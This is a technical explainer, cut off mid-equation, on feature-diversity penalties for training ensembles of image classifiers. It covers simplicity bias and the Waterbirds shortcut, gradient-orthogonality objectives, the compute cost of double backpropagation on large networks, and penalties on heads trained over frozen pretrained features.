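# Feature-Diversity Penalties on Large Pretrained Networks and in Foundation-Model Fine-Tuning

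## What is a feature-diversity penalty?

A feature-diversity penalty is an extra term added to the training loss when someone trains several neural networks on the same data. The term grows when two of the networks respond to the same aspects of the input, so training pushes them apart. The aim is for all the networks to get the training examples right using different evidence, so that if one sort of evidence later turns out to be unreliable, at least one network should still work. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) proposed the form of the penalty that most later work builds on, and *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) applied a variant to image recognition.

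An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the weights, turns an image into a feature vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The head, a small classifier of one to a few layers, turns that vector into a score for each possible label. Practitioners usually start from a pretrained backbone, one already trained on a large general collection of images. They can keep its weights fixed and train only a new head, in which case the backbone's outputs are called frozen features, or they can continue training the whole network on the new task, which is called fine-tuning. "Predictor" here means anything that turns an input into a score, whether a full network or just a head.

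### Birds, backgrounds and the simplicity bias

Suppose a network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water and most landbirds are in woods, so both the bird's shape and the background predict the label. The background is much easier to extract, because a patch of blue texture is enough to identify water, whereas shape requires finding the bird and making out its bill and feet. Gradient training tends to produce networks that use the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others, which is known as simplicity bias.

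*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned this example into a dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network fine-tuned on these images had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%.

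In this example, background is a shortcut feature, which many papers call "spurious". It predicts the labels in the training data but stops predicting them when the data change. Shape is the core feature, which still predicts the label after the change. Accuracy on data changed in this way is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong the bias can get in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. They then made images with a handwritten digit from MNIST on top and a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10 below. Zero was always paired with a car and one with a truck. Four standard architectures all reached 100% accuracy using the digit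 alone. Randomly shuffling the photographs among the images had no effect on the networks' outputs, although a network trained only on the photographs could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

In a synthetic variant, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every complex feature was always correct. The networks still used the simple feature and lost about five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test data. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because they all relied on the same simple feature.

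Simplicity bias is usually helpful, but it misleads a network when the simplest pattern in a dataset is an accident of how the data was collected. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions (the nonlinear steps inside a network) that would outperform the usual ones. On standard image classification, they ended up with near copies of the usual functions, but they found gains on other problems, including shortcut learning.

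### Why more of the same data does not settle the matter

More training data can stop a network from relying on a shortcut, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) works out when it does. The paper models a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the rule's complexity plus the number of examples, N, times the average error the rule leaves per example. With few examples, complexity dominates, so the simpler shortcut gives the shorter description. As N grows, the shortcut's extra errors add up until the more complex core feature gives the shorter one. In tests on coloured digits, the dataset size at which real networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted size.

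Waterbirds is a case of this kind, because the background rule misclassifies its few waterbirds on land. If shape and background instead agreed on every labelled training image, which is called complete correlation, both rules would leave the same error. The N term would then be equal for both, and the simpler rule would be preferred however large N became. More data can even do harm. When Marty and colleagues added complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, networks relied on the digit at medium dataset sizes but on the watermarks at large ones.

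Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained networks for medical imaging, language and other uses that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. The networks performed equally well on ordinary held-out data but differently on tests of their behaviour under other conditions.

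When shape and background are perfectly correlated in a set of bird photographs, nothing in the data determines which one the labels refer to. Someone building a habitat detector could use the same pictures and labels, and background would then be the core feature. Information about what the labels mean has to come from outside the training distribution.

### The training objective

A diversity penalty produces candidate predictors but does not supply the information needed to choose among them. To produce them, it needs a measure of what a predictor depends on. This is usually the input gradient, which is the derivative of the output score with respect to each number in the input. For an image, it shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

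With M predictors trained at once, the objective is

total loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_M) + λ × (sum of S(gᵢ, gⱼ) over all pairs of predictors and all training examples)

where Lᵢ is the ordinary prediction loss of predictor i, gᵢ is its gradient at the example in question, S measures how similar two gradients are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two versions of S are in common use:

- dot product, in Teney and colleagues' 2021 paper: S = gᵢ · gⱼ
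- squared cosine, in the papers by Ross and colleagues: S = (gᵢ · gⱼ)² / (‖gᵢ‖² ‖gⱼ‖²)

The squared cosine depends only on the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The dot product also depends on their lengths, so smaller gradients lower it too. It can also be negative, so a penalty based on it rewards gradients that point in opposite directions. Teney and colleagues tried cosine distances and several more elaborate measures and found none better than the plain dot product.

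Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez derived the right-angle criterion from an idea they named local independence. If an input changes by a tiny random amount δ, equally likely in every direction, each predictor's score changes by roughly δ · gᵢ. The correlation between two predictors' changes then equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. When the gradients are at right angles, the correlation is zero, so knowing how one score changed gives no information about the other.

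Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, derived the same dot product geometrically. If the input moves a small step ε in the direction that raises predictor j fastest, predictor i's output should not change. To first order, it changes by ε(gᵢ · gⱼ). They normalised the dot product to a cosine because that worked better in practice.

In a toy version of the bird problem, each photograph is reduced to two numbers, s for shape and b for background, each +1 for "water" and −1 for "land", and s equals b in all the training data. Two predictors that both output b have identical gradients, (0, 1), and incur the full penalty. If one switches to s, its gradient becomes (1, 0) and the penalty vanishes, with no change in training accuracy. But the predictors 2s + b and 2b − s also have gradients at right angles, (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and classify every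 training example correctly, even though each mixes shape with background. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the predictors are not guaranteed to separate features in ways that are meaningful to people.

Images allow a cruder loophole, which Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez had already noticed. Two networks can read alternate pixels of the same object, which makes their gradients orthogonal without any real difference in what they detect. They suggested applying the penalty to a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, an early form of the penalty on frozen features.

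### Train a varied set, then choose

The method therefore has two stages. In the first, all M predictors train together under the objective above. Teney and colleagues got worse results when they trained the predictors one after another, each to differ from those before it. Every new network used another pixel of the same digit, never a different part of the image.

The second stage is to pick one predictor from the set, which requires extra information. This could be a handful of labelled photographs from the new conditions, edited pairs of images, or an expert's examination of which pixels each predictor is sensitive to. A validation set from the training distribution would not work, because the background predictor also does well there, and may even do better, since shape is often the more ambiguous cue. The amount of extra information needed can be small. On microscope slides from hospitals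 absent from training, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found that accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals correlated at 99.87% with accuracy on the full test set. Needing extra information only at this stage is an advantage over several competing methods, which need extra annotation on every training example.

Many published results skip the second stage and use oracle selection, which means reporting the score of whichever member of the set does best on the test distribution. This score is an upper bound on what a user could get. It also rises with the size and spread of the set, whatever causes the spread, so a fair comparison gives the unpenalised baseline a set of the same size.

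### The collage experiment

The clearest demonstration uses a four-tile extension of the digit-and-vehicle images. Each of Teney and colleagues' collages contains an MNIST digit, an SVHN house number, a Fashion-MNIST garment and a CIFAR-10 vehicle. Each tile shows one of two classes, and in training all four tiles predict the label. Four test sets measure which tile a network uses. In each, one tile still matches the label and the other three are random, so a network that ignores the informative tile scores about 50%. The networks were small, with two hidden layers that took raw pixels as input and no backbone. Training the same architecture on collages with only one informative tile gives the upper bound on accuracy.

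| Accuracy (%) of the best network on each test set | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, different seeds, no penalty | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

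Thirty-two networks trained from different seeds all used only the digit. Dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the average only to 65.3%. With the penalty, each of the four tiles was used by at least one network in the set, and 96 networks closed about three quarters of the gap to the upper bound. In the like-for-like comparison, with 32 networks, the gain was already 14 points. These are oracle figures, though, and the 78.5% is an average over four specialist networks, each typically good on one tile and close to chance on the rest.

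The result was also less robust than the table suggests. The 2021 paper reports 73.7% with eight penalised networks. When Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad reran the comparison a year later, eight networks reached 64.2% with the dot product and 63.0% with the squared cosine, against 62.5% with no penalty. The dot product needed 128 networks to reach 79.2%, and the squared cosine reached only 71.9% with 1,024. The pixel loophole caused these weaker results, since each network relied on one or a few isolated pixels.

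To fix this, they added a second penalty that discourages sensitivity to changes that real images never undergo. With this penalty and a final round of training in which each network received only the pixels that mattered most to it, eight networks reached 84.8%, against an upper bound of 85.5%. The second penalty requires a model of how images vary, which they built from unlabelled training and test collages. That model was therefore built partly from collages whose tiles disagree, which is a kind of outside information even without labels.

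Teney and colleagues ran all the experiments in their 2021 paper on one laptop and, for lack of computing power, did not try the penalty on a full-sized network. A large pretrained network can be thousands of times bigger than the ones they tested, and every training step with the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient (double backpropagation). Such a network has also been trained on millions of varied images before fine-tuning, and may already have learned shape as well as background. It is still unclear whether the penalty is computationally practical at that size and whether it would find anything the network does not already contain.

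## What does it cost to train a whole large network with the penalty?

The penalty roughly doubles the arithmetic in each network's training step, so training eight networks with it takes about sixteen times the arithmetic of training one network normally. In timed runs, though, training each network has taken 2.5 to 3.3 times as long as normal. This is practical when the dataset is small, but nobody seems to have trained a set of large pretrained transformers this way. The nearest attempt used ten small convolutional networks.

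### Backpropagating through a gradient

Take a network with L layers. Layer l multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix and applies an activation function φ to each resulting number:

u_l = W_l a_{l−1},  a_l = φ(u_l)

Here a₀ is the input image, and the score for each class is one entry of u_L. Backpropagation runs the layers in reverse. It computes a signal b_l at each layer, which is the derivative of the score with respect to u_l:

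b_l = φ′(u_l) ⊙ (W_{l+1}ᵀ b_{l+1})

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. One more multiplication at the bottom gives the input gradient, g = W₁ᵀ b₁. Computing g therefore takes a trip up through every layer and a trip back down, and each weight matrix takes part in both.

The penalty is a function of g, so training needs the derivative of that whole round trip with respect to every weight. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the two trips as a single network of twice the depth and backpropagates through it. One training step then has four passes:

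1. Run the network forward and keep each layer's values.
2. Run backward from the chosen score to the input, which gives g, and keep each layer's signal b_l.
3. Compare g with the other networks' gradients and compute q, the derivative of the penalty with respect to g. Send q back through pass 2. Pass 2 ran from output to input, so this pass runs from input to output.
4. Continue back through pass 1, from output to input, adding the prediction loss's own signal at the top.

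A network with one unit and two weights shows what passes 3 and 4 contribute. Let f(x) = w₂ φ(w₁x), so that g = w₂ w₁ φ′(w₁x). Then

∂g/∂w₁ = w₂ φ′(w₁x) + w₂ w₁ x φ″(w₁x)

The first term comes from pass 3, because w₁ is a factor in the backward computation. The second comes from pass 4, because changing w₁ also moves the unit to a different point on its activation curve, where the slope may differ.

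The ReLU activation outputs zero for negative numbers and copies positive ones. Its slope is constant on each side of zero, so φ″ is zero and the second term vanishes. Etmann shows that the same happens in deep ReLU networks when the penalty acts on raw class scores. Pass 4 is then unnecessary for the penalty but still required for the prediction loss, so the step takes no less computation. The penalty also gives no gradient to the biases, the constants that each layer adds to u_l. Its value jumps whenever a weight change pushes a unit across zero.

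Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun named the technique double backpropagation in 1991. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017), Drucker and LeCun had to work out the derivatives by hand and could only test the technique on very small networks. Modern libraries compute these derivatives automatically.

### Counting the matrix products

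Nearly all of the work is in matrix products, so it is enough to count how many each linear layer needs.

| Pass | Ordinary step | Step with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Backward to the input gradient | none | 1 |
| 3. Back through pass 2 | none | 2 |
| 4. Back through pass 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total per linear layer | 3 | 6 |

Passes 3 and 4 each need two products, one to carry the signal to the next layer and one to give the gradient for the weights. Etmann counts 4L − 1 operations with a penalty and 2L − 1 without, leaving out the products for the weight gradients. Including them gives 6L − 1 and 3L − 1. Etmann also gives a higher figure of 5L − 2 for when the prediction loss has its own backward pass. A library that differentiates the sum of the loss and the penalty avoids this extra pass because the two signals add at the top of pass 4.

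Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) count nine products per layer in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, but for a penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights. That gradient needs an extra product in every layer before the second differentiation begins.

Transformers differ slightly from the table because their attention step multiplies activations by other activations, and both factors depend on the input. Each such product therefore takes nine units of compute with the penalty and three without. In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers and about 86 million weights, these products make up only about 4% of the total.

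The count also applies only if the penalty uses one score per image. Penalising the gradients of all the class scores would require running passes 2 and 3 once per class, or 1,000 times on ImageNet. Teney and colleagues use the highest class score, and Varga and colleagues, who penalise the size of the gradient, use a random mixture of the scores.

The number of pairs adds little computation. M networks form M(M−1)/2 pairs, so eight networks form 28. Pairs are compared only between passes 2 and 3, and each comparison is a dot product with one term for each number in the image. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 numbers, so 28 comparisons take about 4 million multiply-adds, while one forward pass of ViT-B/16 takes more than 17 billion. After that, each network needs only its own vector q, which for the dot-product penalty is the sum of the other networks' gradients. Passes 3 and 4 therefore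 run once per network, regardless of how many pairs it belongs to.

### Eight copies of ViT-B/16

PyTorch's model library, torchvision, lists ViT-B/16 at 17.56 billion multiply-adds for a forward pass on one 224-pixel image. Multiplying this figure by the number of products per layer gives the compute needed for a training step.

| Set-up | Multiply-adds per image | Relative to one ordinary copy |
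|---|---|---|
| One copy, ordinary training | 53 billion | 1 |
| Eight copies, no penalty | 421 billion | 8 |
| Eight copies with the penalty | 843 billion | 16 |
| Eight copies with the penalty, held in memory one at a time | 1,124 billion | 21 |

If a data-centre GPU sustains 50 trillion multiply-adds per second, a reasonable figure for this kind of model, one pass over the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would take about 80 seconds for the penalised set and 5 seconds for one ordinary copy. A hundred passes with the penalised set would take a little over two hours. On ImageNet, a single pass would take about six hours instead of 22 minutes. Compute alone is therefore no reason to avoid fine-tuning whole networks on a dataset the size of Waterbirds, although searching over penalty strengths and random seeds multiplies the compute needed.

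Memory is often the tighter limit. An ordinary step stores each layer's input until the backward pass has used it. With the penalty, the step must also store the backward signals, which roughly doubles the total. The members of an ordinary ensemble can be trained one after another, but here pass 3 in one network uses the input gradients of all the others. The straightforward program therefore holds all eight doubled graphs at once, which takes about sixteen times the memory of one ordinary copy.

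The last row of the table uses a method that avoids this. The program first computes all eight input gradients and discards the graphs. Then, for each network in turn, it recomputes that network's gradient with its graph and treats the other seven gradients as constants. The weight updates are the same, because a network's weights affect the penalty only through that network's own gradient. This method takes eight products per layer instead of six.

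### Measured slowdowns

Two groups have timed gradient penalties on whole networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained Swin-B, a vision transformer about the size of ViT-B/16, on eight V100 GPUs. A batch took 0.749 seconds in ordinary training and 1.848 seconds with a penalty on the input gradient, or 2.5 times as long. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, trained ten ResNet-18s, which are small convolutional networks, on one A100 GPU. An epoch took about 31 seconds without their pairwise penalty and 101 seconds with it, or 3.3 times as long. Part of the increase comes from a second forward pass, which they report running to get the input gradients instead of reusing the first. At these rates, training eight penalised copies would take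 20 to 26 times as much GPU time as training one ordinary copy.

These figures help to settle a disagreement in the literature. Varga and colleagues wrote in 2017 that tensor libraries could handle gradient penalties on networks hundreds of layers deep without excessive extra computation. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks. For a single network, the first view has held up better. In theory, too, differentiating a gradient along one direction takes about as much computation as computing the gradient, and according to an article on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog, JAX and PyTorch can do it efficiently.

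Software support is another difficulty. In 2023, PyTorch introduced fused attention kernels, which compute attention without storing the full table of weights between image patches. These kernels had a first derivative but no second, so double backpropagation stopped with an error unless the user switched to the slower plain implementation. Anyone planning a run should first check whether the kernels in their version support second derivatives.

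### Cheaper routes

Finite differences replace the second derivative with a subtraction. Finlay and Oberman wanted small input gradients so that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image would be less likely to fool the network. Their method computes the gradient of the loss ℓ in the usual way, scales it to length one to get a direction d, and holds d fixed. It then penalises

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

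which is close to the squared length of the gradient when the step h is small. They used h = 0.01. Training on this expression takes only first derivatives. They found it roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST digits, and roughly 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 took about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, against 20.3 hours for ordinary training.

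They trained one network at a time, but the idea also works for a diversity penalty. Once pass 2 has computed every network's gradient, each network's vector q is fixed, and g · q is the rate at which that network's score changes as the input moves along q. This rate can be estimated from the score at x and at x + hq, so each network still needs only one extra evaluation, however many partners it has.

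This takes seven matrix products rather than six: two to find the gradient, one for the extra evaluation and four to backpropagate through both evaluations. But every pass is an ordinary one, which can use the fast kernels and needs no record of the backward signals. For their weight-gradient penalty, Karakida and colleagues counted six products with finite differences and nine without, a ratio of 1.5, but training ResNets with finite differences was more than twice as fast.

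Finite differences sacrifice accuracy. If h is too large, the estimate includes the curvature of the score as well as its slope. Finlay and Oberman welcome this because a flatter loss also makes a network harder to fool. For diversity it is a weakness, because a network could lower the estimate by curving its score until the curvature cancels the slope, without turning its gradient away from the others. If h is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference, and Karakida and colleagues found numerical instability at small steps.

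Training also takes less computation if each batch penalises only one randomly chosen pair of networks and multiplies the result by the number of pairs, which leaves the average penalty unchanged. With eight networks, the chosen two then need six products per layer and the other six need three. Total computation falls from 16 times that of training one network without the penalty to 10 times. However, the penalty becomes noisier, because each pair is penalised on average once every 28 steps, at 28 times the strength. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification*, a later method that rewards predictors for disagreeing instead of comparing their gradients, also avoids computing every pair.

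To save compute, Trinh and colleagues also suggest computing the penalty only every few epochs or on only part of each batch, but they did not test either. Penalising a quarter of the steps, or a quarter of the images, also reduces the compute for eight copies to 10. The networks may drift back towards the simplest feature during the unpenalised steps.

None of these savings can reduce the compute below what it takes to train eight networks without the penalty. Reducing it further requires the predictors to share layers, and small heads on one frozen backbone share nearly all of them.

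### A norm penalty on one transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran double backpropagation at the largest scale of the experiments here, but they used it for a norm penalty. This penalty sums the absolute values of the entries in one network's input gradient, which pushes that network to be less sensitive to every pixel. The computation is the same as for a diversity penalty except for the vector q that enters pass 3. Under both penalties q depends on the network's own gradient, but under a diversity penalty it also depends on its partners' gradients.

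They aimed to match adversarial training, which makes a network robust by training it on images altered to fool it. They compared against PGD-3, which takes three steps to find each altered image. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so with the training step itself, PGD-3 needs eight passes per batch. They count five for the norm penalty. In their measurements, training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training.

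They trained one pretrained Swin-B with the norm penalty and another with adversarial training, each for 100 epochs on ImageNet. They then tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. The penalised network classified 51.6% of the attacked images correctly, the adversarially trained one 56.1%, and an ordinary network none. On unaltered images, the penalised network scored 77.8%, about six points below an ordinary network.

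Earlier attempts at the same idea had done poorly on ImageNet, mainly because of the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, and made a copy with the smooth GELU activation, which most vision transformers use. They briefly retrained the copy to recover from the swap, then trained both networks with the norm penalty. The ReLU network's ordinary accuracy fell sharply and its robustness barely rose, while the GELU network came close to its adversarially trained counterpart.

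This fits the derivation above, where ReLU removes one of the two routes by which the penalty reaches the weights and makes the penalty jump. If the same holds for diversity penalties, modern transformers should be easier to train with them than older convolutional networks, but the experiment did not include a transformer.

A norm penalty does not produce diversity as a by-product either. When Teney and colleagues tried one on their collages, the best networks in a set of 32 averaged 62.3% across the four test sets, no better than without a penalty, and all of them relied on the digit. The Swin result therefore shows that second derivatives are practical for a large transformer on ImageNet, but not whether several such transformers would learn different features.

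### A pairwise penalty on ten whole networks

Teney and colleagues did not try their method on full-scale networks, but they saw nothing in it that ruled this out. Trinh and colleagues came closest to running that experiment. Their method, FoRDE, trains ten complete ResNet-18s from scratch and compares the gradients of the true label's score between every pair. It scales each gradient to length one and adds a repulsion term that is largest when two gradients coincide. They also ran the original form of the penalty, the squared-cosine penalty of Ross and colleagues, on the same networks.

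They tested on the 32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the somewhat larger images of TinyImageNet. They then repeated the tests on copies of the test images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage. The figures are the accuracy of all ten networks combined.

| Accuracy (%) of ten networks combined | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
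|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3 | 78.1 | 81.8 | 54.3 | 71.6 | 31.8 |
| Squared cosine | 96.4 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 54.4 | 71.5 | 31.2 |
| FoRDE, equal weighting | 96.3 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 54.1 | not reported | not reported |
| FoRDE, weighted by variance | 96.1 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 32.2 |

The squared-cosine penalty made almost no difference, and FoRDE with equal weighting did little better. Clear gains, about two points on the corrupted CIFAR images, came only when FoRDE's repulsion was strongest along the directions in which the training images vary most. Because the gradients have a fixed length, this weighting makes the networks depend more on those directions and less on low-variance ones, which are unreliable when images are noisy.

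Some of the gain may therefore come from steering the networks towards sturdier features rather than from making them differ. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving the unpenalised ensemble a prior on its first-layer weights that also favours high-variance directions. Its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 rose only from 78.1% to 78.7%, so the steering explains at most part of the improvement.

Whether the penalty is worth three times the training compute depends on how it compares with training three times as many ordinary networks. Trinh and colleagues made that comparison with a smaller convolutional network, WideResNet16x4. On corrupted images, ten penalised networks did as well as or better than thirty unpenalised ones, judged by the probability they gave to the correct label. The two sets take about the same compute to train, but the set of ten takes a third as much to run. On clean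 images, the penalised sets did slightly worse than unpenalised sets of the same size.

The penalty was designed for shortcuts that stay fully visible but stop predicting the label. These experiments instead test it on noise and blur, which damage all the features in an image to some degree, and they average the ten networks rather than picking the one that uses the core feature. A ResNet-18 also has only about an eighth as many weights as ViT-B/16. When the group used a pretrained vision transformer, they froze it and trained small networks on its outputs.

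### Diversity inside one transformer

Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, avoid the compute needed for several networks by applying the penalty within one. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, each gathering information from the image patches in its own way, and are not classifiers despite the name.

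The method computes the gradient of the top class score with respect to a layer's input once for each attention head, counting only the signal that passes through that head. These partial gradients add up to the full gradient. The penalty is the squared cosine between the partial gradients of every pair of heads, averaged over the image patches. This replaces the factor M with one backward computation through the layer per head.

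At test time, the method can also switch off all but one attention head. Nicolicioiu and colleagues choose which head to keep by its accuracy on labelled images from the changed distribution, so the results with selection are upper bounds. In the digit-and-vehicle images, the vehicle is the true label, and the digit matches it in 90% of training images. Out-of-distribution accuracy on this task rose from 56.9% for an ordinary transformer to 70.1% with both the penalty and selection.

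On Waterbirds, the ordinary transformer had an average out-of-distribution accuracy of 83.4%. Selecting one attention head raised that to 85.7% without the penalty, so ordinary training had already divided the features among the heads to some extent. Selecting one head after training with the penalty gave 88.0%. The penalty without selection gave 83.9%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

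## How does the penalty work on frozen pretrained features?

On frozen features, the penalty compares the feature gradients of small heads instead of the input gradients of whole networks. The backbone processes each image once and the heads train on the stored features, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of thousands. But heads can satisfy the penalty without being usefully different. Two heads can have orthogonal feature gradients and still score each real image nearly the same, because a backbone's features are correlated and most combinations of them hardly vary between real images.

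### The procedure

A run has four steps:

1. Run the pretrained backbone on every training image and store its output, the feature vector h.
2. Create M heads with different random starting weights.
3. Feed the same batch of stored vectors to all the heads. For each head, compute the prediction loss and the feature gradient gᵢ, which is the derivative of the head's highest class score with respect to h.
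4. Add λ times the sum of S(gᵢ, gⱼ) over all pairs of heads, then update the heads' weights and leave the backbone alone.

Choosing one head afterwards takes the same outside information as choosing among whole networks.

Storage is rarely a problem. ResNet-50, a common convolutional backbone, outputs 2,048 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, the features of the whole Waterbirds training set fit in 39 megabytes. Using stored features does rule out the common practice of cropping and flipping each image differently on every pass, unless the user stores features for several versions of each image.

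Researchers can choose where the backbone ends and the head begins. In 2021, Teney and colleagues chose this point according to the computing power they had, and gave each head two hidden layers so that the heads could compute different functions of the same features. The cut also determines what the penalty compares. Most ResNets end by averaging each channel (one feature, measured at every position in the image) over all positions. Cutting after this pooling step leaves only channels to compare, while cutting before it keeps a spatial grid, so heads can also differ in which positions they use. When Teney and colleagues repeated their collage experiments on frozen features in 2022, they cut a ResNet-18 in the middle, where its output is an 8 × 8 grid with 128 channels.

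### The operation count

The heads still need double backpropagation, but only through their own few layers. In one of the 2021 experiments, 64 heads learned to classify photographs into six activities from ResNet-50 features. Each head had two hidden layers of 512 units and about 1.3 million weights. An ordinary training step takes three matrix products per layer and a step with the penalty takes six, so the arithmetic per image is roughly as follows.

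| Computation | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|
| One forward pass of ResNet-50 | 4.1 billion |
| One training step for 64 heads, no penalty | 0.25 billion |
| One training step for 64 heads with the penalty | 0.50 billion |
| One training step for 64 whole ResNet-50s with the penalty | 1,570 billion |

A penalised step for all 64 heads takes about an eighth as much arithmetic as one forward pass of the same batch through the ResNet-50 backbone, and about 1/3,100 as much as a penalised step for 64 whole networks. The 2,016 pairwise comparisons add less than 1% to the heads' total. Each head trained for 200 steps on batches of 256 images, so the entire run took about as much arithmetic as passing 6,300 images through the backbone once.

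Teney and colleagues used a laptop with a GeForce GTX 1050 Ti, an entry-level graphics card. They also trained 96 classifiers at once on it, but these were the collage networks, which read 256 pixels and have about 4,400 weights each. Because all the classifiers have the same shape and use the same batches, a program can compute them in parallel as one wide layer divided into groups. Memory then grows in proportion to the number of classifiers, but training time grows more slowly.

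### Multiplying the gradient by the feature

For pooled features, Teney and colleagues found that a modified penalty worked clearly better than the plain one. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the feature vector before comparing two heads:

S = Σₖ (hₖ g₁ₖ)(hₖ g₂ₖ)

where k runs over the channels. They adapted the idea from Grad-CAM, a technique for showing which parts of an image drive a prediction. The gradient g₁ₖ is the amount by which head 1's score would change if channel k changed. The product hₖ g₁ₖ is closer to the amount that channel k contributes to the score in this particular image. For a linear head, the products add up exactly to the score, apart from the constant term.

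The difference matters because pooled ResNet features are never negative and many are close to zero in any given image. Suppose an image has features (3, 0) and two heads have gradients (1, 5) and (1, −5). Both heads get their score entirely from the first channel, because the second is zero. The plain dot product of the gradients is 1 − 25 = −24, which wrongly suggests that the heads are strongly opposed. The modified penalty is 3 × 3 + 0 = 9, which correctly indicates that they are similar.

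### Linear heads

A linear head computes the score w · h + c from the features h, where w is a weight vector and c a constant. The derivative with respect to h is w for every image. The penalty therefore only requires the two heads' weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, to be at right angles, and it doesn't depend on the training examples or need second derivatives. If the penalty is the dot product w₁ · w₂, its derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂, so each training step moves head 1's weights slightly along −w₂. With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector, and the gradient of the top score is the weight vector of the top-scoring class, so the penalty still needs no second derivatives.

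A linear head's decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to its weight vector w, so two heads with orthogonal weights have boundaries that cross at right angles. Ross and colleagues note that a D-dimensional space has room for at most D mutually perpendicular boundaries.

Linear heads don't need a penalty, because a program can make them exactly orthogonal. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee et al., 2023) learns a series of directions in feature space, each the best predictor of the label among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After every gradient step, it applies QR decomposition, a standard routine that turns a set of vectors into perpendicular ones, so there is no λ to tune. It then uses a few labelled images from the new conditions to fit a small linear layer that combines the directions instead of picking one. With the features stored, Chen, Lee and colleagues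 completed nearly 30,000 training runs within 24 hours on four ordinary processors and no GPU.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues did something similar for nonlinear heads (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023). They trained heads with one hidden layer of 100 units on ResNet-50 features and found that the heads used very few of the 2,048 dimensions. On Waterbirds, they combined the part of one image's features that lay along three particular directions with the rest of another image's features. The head still predicted the first image's label 91.5% of the time, compared with its ordinary accuracy of 91.9%. To get a second head that relied on different features, they removed the first head's directions from the features and trained the new head on the remainder.

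The second head could not use the three directions that the first one used. Among images with the same label, the two heads' scores still had a correlation of 93.8%, compared with 99.7% for two heads trained independently. Separate directions in feature space can evidently carry much the same information.

### Right angles in feature space and in pixel space

The chain rule shows how far the frozen-feature penalty departs from the original one. Let J be the backbone's Jacobian at a given image, the matrix whose entry in row k and column p is the rate at which feature k changes with pixel p. Head i's input gradient is then Jᵀgᵢ, and the dot product of two heads' input gradients is

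(Jᵀg₁) · (Jᵀg₂) = g₁ᵀ J Jᵀ g₂

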